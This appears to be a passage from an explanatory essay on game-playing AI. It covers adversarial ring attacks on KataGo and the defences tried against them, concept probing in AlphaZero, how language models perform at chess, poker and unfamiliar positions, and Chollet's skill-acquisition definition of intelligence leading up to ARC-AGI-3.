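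The attacker also beat the original version of KataGo, which lacked the rule about passing. Search helped KataGo only a little. The table measures search in simulations per move, as the account of AlphaZero does.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

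The attacker loses even to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use the ring without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

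KataGo judges the safety of groups very well in ordinary games, yet it misses a danger that a person can explain to a novice. This is strong evidence of a gap in understanding. KataGo has learned a way of judging safety that differs from the simple rule about empty points, and the two give different results when a group closes into a ring.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 simulations per move. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against a version using 4,096 simulations per move.

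Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own, with more such positions and longer training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, learns a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. A person counting the trees around a pond could make a similar mistake by forgetting where they began and counting the same trees again.

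None of the defences held against attackers trained to beat them. One result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work.

| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
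| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer program had learned only from its own games and, with a lot of search, played at about the level of top professionals. It also misjudged rings of stones, so the usual kind of network cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides make the same misjudgement, so neither is likely to set a trap that depends on it, and training seldom produces the games that would correct it.

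Some of the failures suggest that the programs learned to handle particular rings of stones rather than the danger that rings pose in general. After nine rounds of training, the defender beat every earlier attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move. To people, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with. The defence did help, as the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations per move.

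The researchers also found an attack that doesn't rely on a ring-shaped group. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations per move, but worked less well against deeper search. Ring-shaped groups remain the main weakness. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that the attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer program still targeted such groups.

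A mixture of the two kinds of network may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixed network with a conventional one on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. The mixed network cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is an improvement on known examples, but KataGo's extra training had also worked on known examples. Training a new attacker against the mixed network would be a better test.

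### Average strength and worst-case strength

"Superhuman" can mean that a program beats people on average or that no opponent can beat it reliably. Suppose a program scores $s_o$ against opponent $o$, where 1 means winning every game, and meets that opponent in a share $p_o$ of its games. Its average score $A$ and worst-case score $W$ are

$$A = \sum_o p_o s_o \qquad\qquad W = \min_o s_o$$

A program could meet 1,000 opponents equally often, win every game against 999 of them, and average only 0.03 points per game against the last, who knows a trick. Its overall average would be 0.999 despite that worst case. The trick would barely affect its rating, because ratings depend on the opponents a player happens to meet.

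Elo ratings also assume that players can be ranked on a single scale. By the Elo formula, an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo should be rated about 620 points higher. But KataGo easily beats amateurs, who beat the attacker, so no set of three ratings can describe these results.

Perfect play in Go would be safe against every opponent, like an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker. Some forms of self-play lead to perfect play in theory, but real training falls far short of it, and KataGo's results show how exploitable a program can remain. Wang and colleagues suggest trying counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Libratus, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the findings may not hold for the best chess programs.

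KataGo is still far stronger than people at ordinary Go, as a match in July 2026 showed. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, this put him an estimated 18½ points ahead at the start of the deciding game. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won that game by 11½ points, so KataGo outplayed him by about seven points from the starting position.

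Shin beat KataGo with sound, quiet play. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) says he avoided fights and concentrated on securing territory. The best player in the world needed a head start of two stones, whereas a researcher who knew about the ring could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win. Programs therefore beat the best people at Go in normal play, but they don't beat everyone who knows their weaknesses.

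The attackers had an arguably unfair advantage, because they practised against a KataGo that never changed. Nobody has been able to freeze Lee Sedol and play millions of games against him. If someone could, they might find a trick that beat him too, so we can't conclude that people have no such weaknesses. But KataGo's failure with the ring is still evidence of a gap in its understanding, because amateurs handle the ring correctly.

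### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The evidence for understanding comes from looking inside a program. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero's chess network had developed concepts that people use, such as king safety or the threat of a particular capture. The network had learned from self-play alone, so nobody had given it these concepts.

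They used a technique called probing. When a network processes a position $x$, each of its layers produces a list of numbers $z(x)$. The researchers took a concept that a conventional program could score, and looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w \cdot z(x) + b \approx c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the concept's score in that position. They fitted the weights on some positions and tested them on others. If the prediction works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form. The formula has to be simple, because a more powerful one might work out the concept for itself from the arrangement of the pieces. By repeating this for different layers and stages of training, the researchers could see where and when each concept appeared.

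Many human concepts became easy to predict as AlphaZero's training went on. The researchers also tried to use a few human concepts to reproduce the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the number and type of pieces explained much of the estimate. The implied values of the pieces settled close to those in chess books, which count a knight or bishop as about three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Mobility and king safety became important later. AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the time many of the concepts appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games from different stages of training and saw a similar order, with the value of pieces first, then king safety, and then a sense of which attacks would succeed.

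A well-known weakness of probing is that it can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, you could estimate a country's wealth from the lights in a satellite photograph, even though the camera has no concept of wealth. The results on piece values are more convincing because they concern how the network itself evaluates positions, but they are also correlations.

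### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probing can only find concepts that researchers already have names for. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new ones in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers. For positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play, they looked for a direction that satisfied

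$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

where $z^{+}$ comes from the line AlphaZero chose and $z^{-}$ from a worse one. They preferred directions that used few of the numbers, since these should be simpler ideas.

This produced many candidates, so the researchers applied two tests. First, a concept had to be teachable. After training on positions that illustrated it, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at choosing the right move in other positions that involved it. Second, the concept had to be new, meaning that it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. Most candidates failed the first test.

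Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved one set without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the second set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The sets were small, so the lowest gain was one extra correct answer out of 16 and the highest was five out of 12. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary practice could explain part of the gain. The researchers say that some differences between AlphaZero and people come from their aims, since AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position by assuming that both sides play perfectly.

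The fact that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero does not by itself show that it understands chess, because Browne also learned from Thompson's table, which has no understanding. The earlier steps are better evidence. The researchers found a single direction in the network that was connected with good moves in many different positions, and another network could learn from examples of it. A table of results contains only separate entries and has no such directions.

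### How much the errors count against understanding

The studies of AlphaZero and KataGo concern different games, so they do not directly contradict each other. A network could also have useful general concepts and still misapply one in rare cases, as KataGo may do. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity when given a position with a ring and almost the same position with the ring broken, and found clear differences in a few parts of one layer. Training against the attack changed largely the same parts. The network may therefore have already been somewhat sensitive to rings but used that information incorrectly.

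Some image-recognition programs make similar errors. They label photographs very accurately but go badly wrong after changes too small for a person to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that these programs had not learned the true concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that looks solid only on natural examples. That description fits KataGo's judgement of rings fairly well, but it is too harsh for its knowledge of Go as a whole. KataGo has beaten strong players in positions that nobody had ever seen, where superficial knowledge would have failed.

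Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend the networks by pointing to optical illusions. People misjudge the lengths of two lines because of the arrowheads at their ends, and nobody thinks this proves that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that when image programs seem to be fooled, they are often responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see.

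The comparison with illusions is less helpful for judging whether KataGo understands Go. The safety of groups is central to the game, so a player who misjudges it in one kind of shape does not fully understand something basic. People can also learn to allow for an illusion. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer but knows they are equal. KataGo's network stays the same from game to game unless its developers retrain it, so it can lose a ring-shaped group in one game and lose another in the same way in the next.

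## What carries over from one game to other tasks

A program could understand every position in Go and still be useless for anything else. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go, but with a separate network trained for each game. The name AlphaZero refers to both the training method and these networks, and the method is far more general than any one network.

### Three kinds of generality

When people call a game-playing system general, they may mean any of three things:

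1. Developers can use the same algorithm for many games, training a new network for each.
2. One trained network can play many games.
3. The system uses what it learned in a game to do better at other tasks.

AlphaZero is general only in the sense that the same algorithm can train a network for each game. The network trained on chess has no way to take in a Go position or choose a Go move, and its 44 million training games of chess contributed nothing to AlphaZero's Go.

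MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, made the algorithm more widely usable. AlphaZero's search relies on the rules to work out what the board will look like after each move it considers. MuZero's developers did not build the rules into its search. The program learns three functions instead:

$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

Here $o$ is what the program observes, such as the current board or the last few screens of a video game, and $h$ turns it into a list of numbers, $s_0$. For each imagined move $a_k$, the function $g$ predicts the immediate reward $r_k$ and the next list of numbers $s_k$. From each list, $f$ estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go, as AlphaZero's network does. Training corrects these predictions by comparing them with what happens in actual games. The numbers don't have to describe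 the board and only need to keep track of whatever affects the program's predictions.

MuZero roughly matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and did better on average than earlier programs across 57 Atari video games. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so MuZero came no closer than AlphaZero to being a single system that could play many games. It also had some help from the rules, because the software that ran its games supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner of each game.

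A language model can play many games with one network, because anyone can describe a game to it in words. This does not by itself show that skill at one task transfers to another. A model may be able to play chess and draft contracts because its training text contained many examples of both, not because learning one helped it learn the other.

Testing for transfer requires a comparison. Researchers could copy a trained network, give one copy extra training on chess and the other the same amount of training on something else, and then test both on contracts. The difference between their scores would be the effect of chess. A fair study of chess lessons in schools would use the same design, but the two copies would start out identical, unlike two classes of children. Most chess tests of language models use the models as their developers released them, so they can show that a model has two skills,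 but not that one produced the other.

### Strong engines with no other skills

On 19 April 2026, a list that ranks chess programs rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. No person has reached 2900 on the international list for human players, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Neither program can play draughts, which uses the same board, or answer a question about chess.

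This narrowness comes from the training, not the type of network. DeepMind has also trained a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With 270 million adjustable numbers and no search, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, a free chess website. It can do nothing but play chess, because its developers trained it only on chess positions and Stockfish's evaluations of them. A transformer trained on text can discuss the history of chess but may play chess badly.

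### Broad models with little chess skill

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play chess, at first against an opponent that moved at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could get the current board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it repeatedly failed to do any of these correctly.

Many models could not beat even the random player. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 45% of their games on average, while the other models won 0.7%. The random player seldom checkmated these other models, but 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions, and most of the rest were draws. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which could write essays and working software, won one game, lost two and drew 27.

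The researchers then had the strongest models play a chess engine with adjustable strength. They gave each model the rating at which the Elo formula predicts its actual total score, with a small correction because the models always played Black. The highest rating was 758, for OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting. On the same scale, which comes from chess.com, the site's average user is rated 611 and Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839.

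The estimated rating of 758 is rough. o3 scored 72% against the engine at a strength of 750, which by itself would suggest a rating above 900. Timeouts and other technical failures also counted in these games and may have lowered the estimate. But o3 scored only 3% against the engine at 1375, so it was not a strong player.

Results also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model the position and carries out its moves. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 73% against the random player when it had to request the board and the legal moves, but 97% when the harness supplied both. Its chess ability was the same each time, so the test partly measured how well it could operate the harness.

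Models with broader abilities have not always played better chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites an estimated chess rating of about 1700 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that predicted the next move without reasoning in words. GPT-4o, a later model that was more capable in most respects, could hardly beat random play. The two tests presented the game differently, which may explain part of this gap.

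Even so, chess skill in language models is partly related to their other abilities. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' chess scores and their scores on a competitive programming test. This fits the evidence for a general factor in language models, though many models that programmed well played chess poorly.

### Chess results from 2026

Newer models play much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) gives ratings for several general models at high reasoning settings. It also rates Queen, the team's own language model, which contains a chess engine's network. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths.

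| Player | Rating | Scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3652 | Engine list | April 2026 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | Lichess | October 2026 |
| Queen | 2697 | Lichess | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Lichess | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | Lichess | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | Lichess | October 2026 |
| o3, low reasoning | 758 | chess.com | December 2025 |

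The gap of more than 1,300 points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly be explained by differences between the two studies, though they used different harnesses and ratings on Lichess tend to be higher than on chess.com. By October 2026, the best general models in these tests played like strong club players. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4 or 5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster.

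Cheaper models did less well in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 559 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55%, GPT-5.6 Luna 32% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14%. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost and ran most of them at low or default reasoning settings, so stronger models would probably have done better.

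A chess rating is a poor measure of how broad a system's abilities are, as a comparison of Stockfish and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Stockfish would beat Sol in almost every game of chess but could not attempt any of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a computer. Sol scored 65.7% on that test and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

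### Different rankings at chess and poker

If skill at one game showed a general ability to play games, the same models should rank highest at each. The Game Arena contests between leading models as of February 2026 are a good test of this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every pair of models play 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. The models had no tools and no list of legal moves. To reduce the effect of luck in poker, each pair played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

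| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 5 |
| o3 | 1009 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 |

An eleventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played only chess. The chess ratings compare these models with one another and set the weakest at zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 does not mean that it plays like a person with that rating. The poker results are also relative to the other models. GPT-5.2 won money about ten times as fast as Pluribus, but Pluribus was playing professionals.

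Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and eighth of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 won at poker and came fourth at chess. Based on their Elo ratings, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 90 points in 100 chess games against GPT-5.2. But its chess lead over Gemini 3 Flash is well within the margin of error, and Flash finished slightly ahead in a second chess contest that started from 20 common openings.

A rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks at chess and poker, and there are $n$ models, then

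$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 138}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.16$$

Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. All ten were also among the best available, and a wider range would probably show more agreement between the chess and poker results. Still, the chess results would have been very little help in picking a poker player from this group.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have lost at poker mainly because it played too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Folding that often loses a lot of chips in a two-player game, because each player has to make a forced bet in every hand. Playing boldly was not enough to win either, as GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first and lost far more than any other player.

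Eight of the models also played Werewolf, a game of discussion and voting in which two secret werewolves try to avoid discovery by the other players. Gemini 3 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second, as they did in chess. The rank correlation between chess and Werewolf is about 0.6, higher than that between chess and poker, even though Werewolf depends on deception and chess involves none. With so few models this could be chance, but it suggests that how similar two games look may not predict whether the same models will do well at both.

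### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A language model has read about a great many chess games, so it might play well by remembering common positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
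- Near-familiar positions came from ten random moves by each side at the start of a game, and were not in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They measured each move by its centipawn loss, the amount by which it worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn. If Stockfish's evaluation for the player was $e_1$ before the move and $e_2$ after it, the loss was

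$$\ell = \min(\max(0,\ e_1 - e_2),\ 1000)$$

Giving away a knight is a loss of about 300, and an illegal move was scored as the maximum loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, followed by the share of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
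| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

The GPT-5 tests took place in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. The GPT-5 figures use a different move notation, but this makes little difference to the model's results.

Every broad model did much worse as the positions became stranger. With two seconds per position, Leela, the narrow program, had an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets and made no illegal moves. It therefore played unfamiliar chess far better than the broad models, whose ability to do many different tasks had not made them reliable across all of chess.

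Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. A random position may well be harder to play, but the rules are the same, so a player who knows them should at most need more time. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and hardly ever in the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. Most illegal moves in the random set came from positions where the player was in check. When GPT-5 used moderate reasoning and was not in check, it made illegal moves in only 0.9% of random positions. Weaker models still did worse in random positions when they were not in check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves, for example, rose from 33% in near-familiar positions to 52% in random ones.

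Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves in random positions includes incomplete replies. Claude wrote out its reasoning instead of giving the short answer the researchers had asked for, and a length limit cut off 40% of its replies. Without those replies, the rate was 54%.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by about 72%. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that it mostly helps models use what they remember, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in random ones. This comparison is misleading because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Even eliminating the loss entirely over 17,000 tokens would average only 5.9% per 1,000. Reasoning also cut illegal moves in random positions from 65% to 12%, which is better evidence and suggests that it does help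 models apply the rules to positions they have never seen.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not see the models' training data, that the three sets differ in more than familiarity, and that they tested no people. People would surely find it harder to choose good moves in random positions too, since even Chase and Simon's master remembered such positions badly. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which players had to detect checks on a board that used letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower but made errors less than 1% of the time. That task is easier than finding a legal move on a crowded board. The models also received each position as a single line of letters and numbers, and a fair test would have to give people the positions in the same form.

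### If a general model became a champion

If a future language model beat the world chess champion without outside help, it would be both broad and superhuman at chess. But the evidence that it was broad would come from its results in law, programming and everything else people had asked it to do, and the chess victory would add little to that evidence.

The victory would also be weaker evidence of other abilities if the model had trained heavily on chess. Such training does not always work. In a 2025 attempt mentioned by Lesort and colleagues, language models trained on chess through reinforcement learning stopped improving when they could solve 25 to 30% of puzzles.

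The rise from 758 to above 2200 in less than a year is hard to interpret. Language models improved at many tasks over the same period, which points to general progress, but developers do not publish enough about their training to rule out extra chess practice. Testing models on random positions would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had mainly learned common patterns should lose much more strength on them than one that could reason from the rules. Testing models on an unfamiliar game would be even more informative.

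### Borrowed chess skill

Queen reached 2697 with help from the chess engine Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model with little chess training to Leela's network, so that the model could use Leela's internal numbers as it wrote. They first taught it to read those numbers by asking questions such as which pieces stood on a particular file. Then they trained it on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of moves. Finally, in seven rounds, Queen analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, a second language model combined the analyses into a better explanation, and Queen learned from that explanation. This resembles the way AlphaZero's network learns from its own search.

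Queen would probably have played very badly without Leela's network. After training on Sol's explanations, the version with the network had a rating of 1782. A version that received the position as text instead had a rating of 514, as did a version that had the network but hadn't been trained to read it. Another small model that lost all 32 of its games was also rated 514, so that seems to be the bottom of the scale.

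In 1,000 positions that each had at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so it does not simply copy Leela. But most of its chess knowledge came from Leela, which had learned through self-play. The researchers think the same method could work in robotics or in operating a computer, wherever someone can supply a suitable expert network. That would make the method reusable, like AlphaZero's, but it would not mean that Queen's chess training gave it any skill in robotics.

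Queen's explanations of chess were not as good as its play. On a scale of 1 to 5 for the use of chess concepts, its explanations scored 2.8, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a far weaker player, scored 3.6. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own style, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than Queen, at 3.3.

A simpler way for a language model to play good chess would be to run Stockfish as a separate program. That is fine for someone who just wants a good move, but the moves should not count as evidence about the model's own reasoning, just as a tournament would disqualify a player who consulted a phone. Game Arena gave its models no tools for a similar reason, and Pleiss and colleagues told theirs not to use any.

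To use a chess engine such as Stockfish, a model has to recognise that it needs one, find it, install it and pass it the position correctly. The same skills would let it use a route planner or a statistics package, so running Stockfish may be better evidence of general ability than playing decent chess unaided. But the resulting chess rating would not measure those skills. A model that could barely operate the engine and one that handled software very well would both play at about 3600, and switching to a weaker engine would lower both ratings without changing either model.

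## Learning an unfamiliar game quickly

Language models' chess results are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how much chess the models have practised. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should account for practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. By this definition, a game the player has never seen is a better test than chess. In March 2026 the best language models could hardly play such games, but by September one was learning them in fewer moves than a typical person.

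### Scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Scope, one of the four terms in Chollet's definition of intelligence, is the set of tasks that a system can learn to do well enough. People have a very broad scope, but it has odd limits. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and that we should judge machines on the kinds of task that people do.

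Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts to practise. Deep Blue's priors were the patterns its developers had written in. People are born with priors too. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, according to which these include basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and space. For example, infants expect an object to go on existing.

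Experience is the useful new information that a system receives during practice. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task demands beyond what worked during practice. Suppose a learner sees two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A learner that remembers both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Noughts and crosses has a generalisation difficulty of zero for a program that has already worked out every possible game, because no position can be new to it.

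### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks in the scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\omega\,\theta\,\frac{D}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the skill the system reaches at a task, $\omega$ is the value we place on that skill, $D$ is the generalisation difficulty, $P$ is the priors and $E$ is the experience. The full version also averages over the courses training might take.

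Chollet measures $D$, $P$ and $E$ by the lengths of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that does the task well enough. $P$ is the share of that program that the system's starting knowledge already supplies. $D$ is the share still missing after combining the starting knowledge with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. $E$ adds up how much of the missing part each lesson could have supplied to a perfect learner.

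Suppose the shortest program for playing a certain game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners start with knowledge that supplies 200 of those bits, and their lessons offer another 600. One learner absorbs each lesson the first time, while the other needs to hear everything five times, and each repetition counts in full because the learner had not yet absorbed the lesson. The remaining 200 bits are in neither their starting knowledge nor the lessons.

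| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, $P$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience, $E$ | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Generalisation difficulty, $D$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $D/(P+E)$ | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If both end up equally good at the game, the formula makes the quick learner four times as intelligent on this task.

### A grandmaster and AlphaZero

To compare AlphaZero with a grandmaster, we first have to decide which part of AlphaZero is the learner. In Chollet's terms, the learner is the training method, and the chess network it produces is only a finished skill. The network learns nothing more after training, so by itself it has no skill-acquisition efficiency.

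| | Grandmaster | AlphaZero's training method |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most of what people do | Board games that a computer can simulate |
| Priors | General assumptions about objects, space and goals | The rules, a search method and a network designed for boards |
| Experience | Tens of thousands of games, plus books and teachers | 44 million games |
| Generalisation difficulty | Higher, because practice covers few of the positions that come up | Lower, because practice covers far more of them |

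Chollet measures experience by useful information, so counting games exaggerates how much more experience AlphaZero had than human players. Its early games were almost random and contained little useful information, while a chess book condenses what generations of players learned. AlphaZero still very probably had much more experience in total.

The grandmaster therefore does better on $D/(P+E)$, while AlphaZero does better on $\theta$ because it becomes the stronger player. If the average covers everything people do, the grandmaster scores much higher, since AlphaZero's method cannot learn most of those tasks and scores zero on them.

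### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate the quantities in the formula, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Any figure for $P$ or $E$ is therefore an estimate. The priors are especially hard to estimate. Chollet accepts that psychologists don't know exactly what people are born with. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet before it plays a new game. Any of that text relevant to the game counts as prior knowledge, but we have no way to tell how much is relevant.

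A slow learner who ends up far better is also not obviously less intelligent. Suppose one student reaches a skill of 0.6 with priors and experience totalling 0.5, and another reaches 1.0 with a total of 1.0. If $\omega$ and $D$ are the same for both, the first student scores higher, 1.2$D$ against 1.0$D$. But if the second student later proves theorems that the first will never understand, most people would hesitate to call the first smarter. AlphaZero is an extreme case of a slow learner who ends up better.

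A defender of the formula could value great skill more highly, so that $\omega$ is larger for the second student. Chollet allows this, since he says the values are subjective. But then whoever chooses the values decides who is more intelligent. It may be better to treat learning speed and final skill as two different things, both of which we sometimes call intelligence.

Learning from little experience matters most when experience is hard to get, as it is for a surgeon. A chess program can practise so easily that its users hardly care how many games it needs. Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a guide to building and testing more flexible machines, not as the only true definition.

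### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. AI systems did poorly on them until OpenAI's reasoning models did well in late 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

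Computers could easily generate and check the puzzles, which became a weakness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, without explaining the code. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code used in ARC puzzles.

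ARC Prize announced a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. It consists of small turn-based video games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the game. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. A language model has to work out what counts as winning, because its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and don't state the goal of the particular game.

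The designers tried to ensure that only Core Knowledge would help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring tasks by program length. They also ran players that chose moves at random, and generally rejected levels that such a player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

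Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps two other sets of 55 games private, one for testing companies' models and one for an annual competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### Scoring against people

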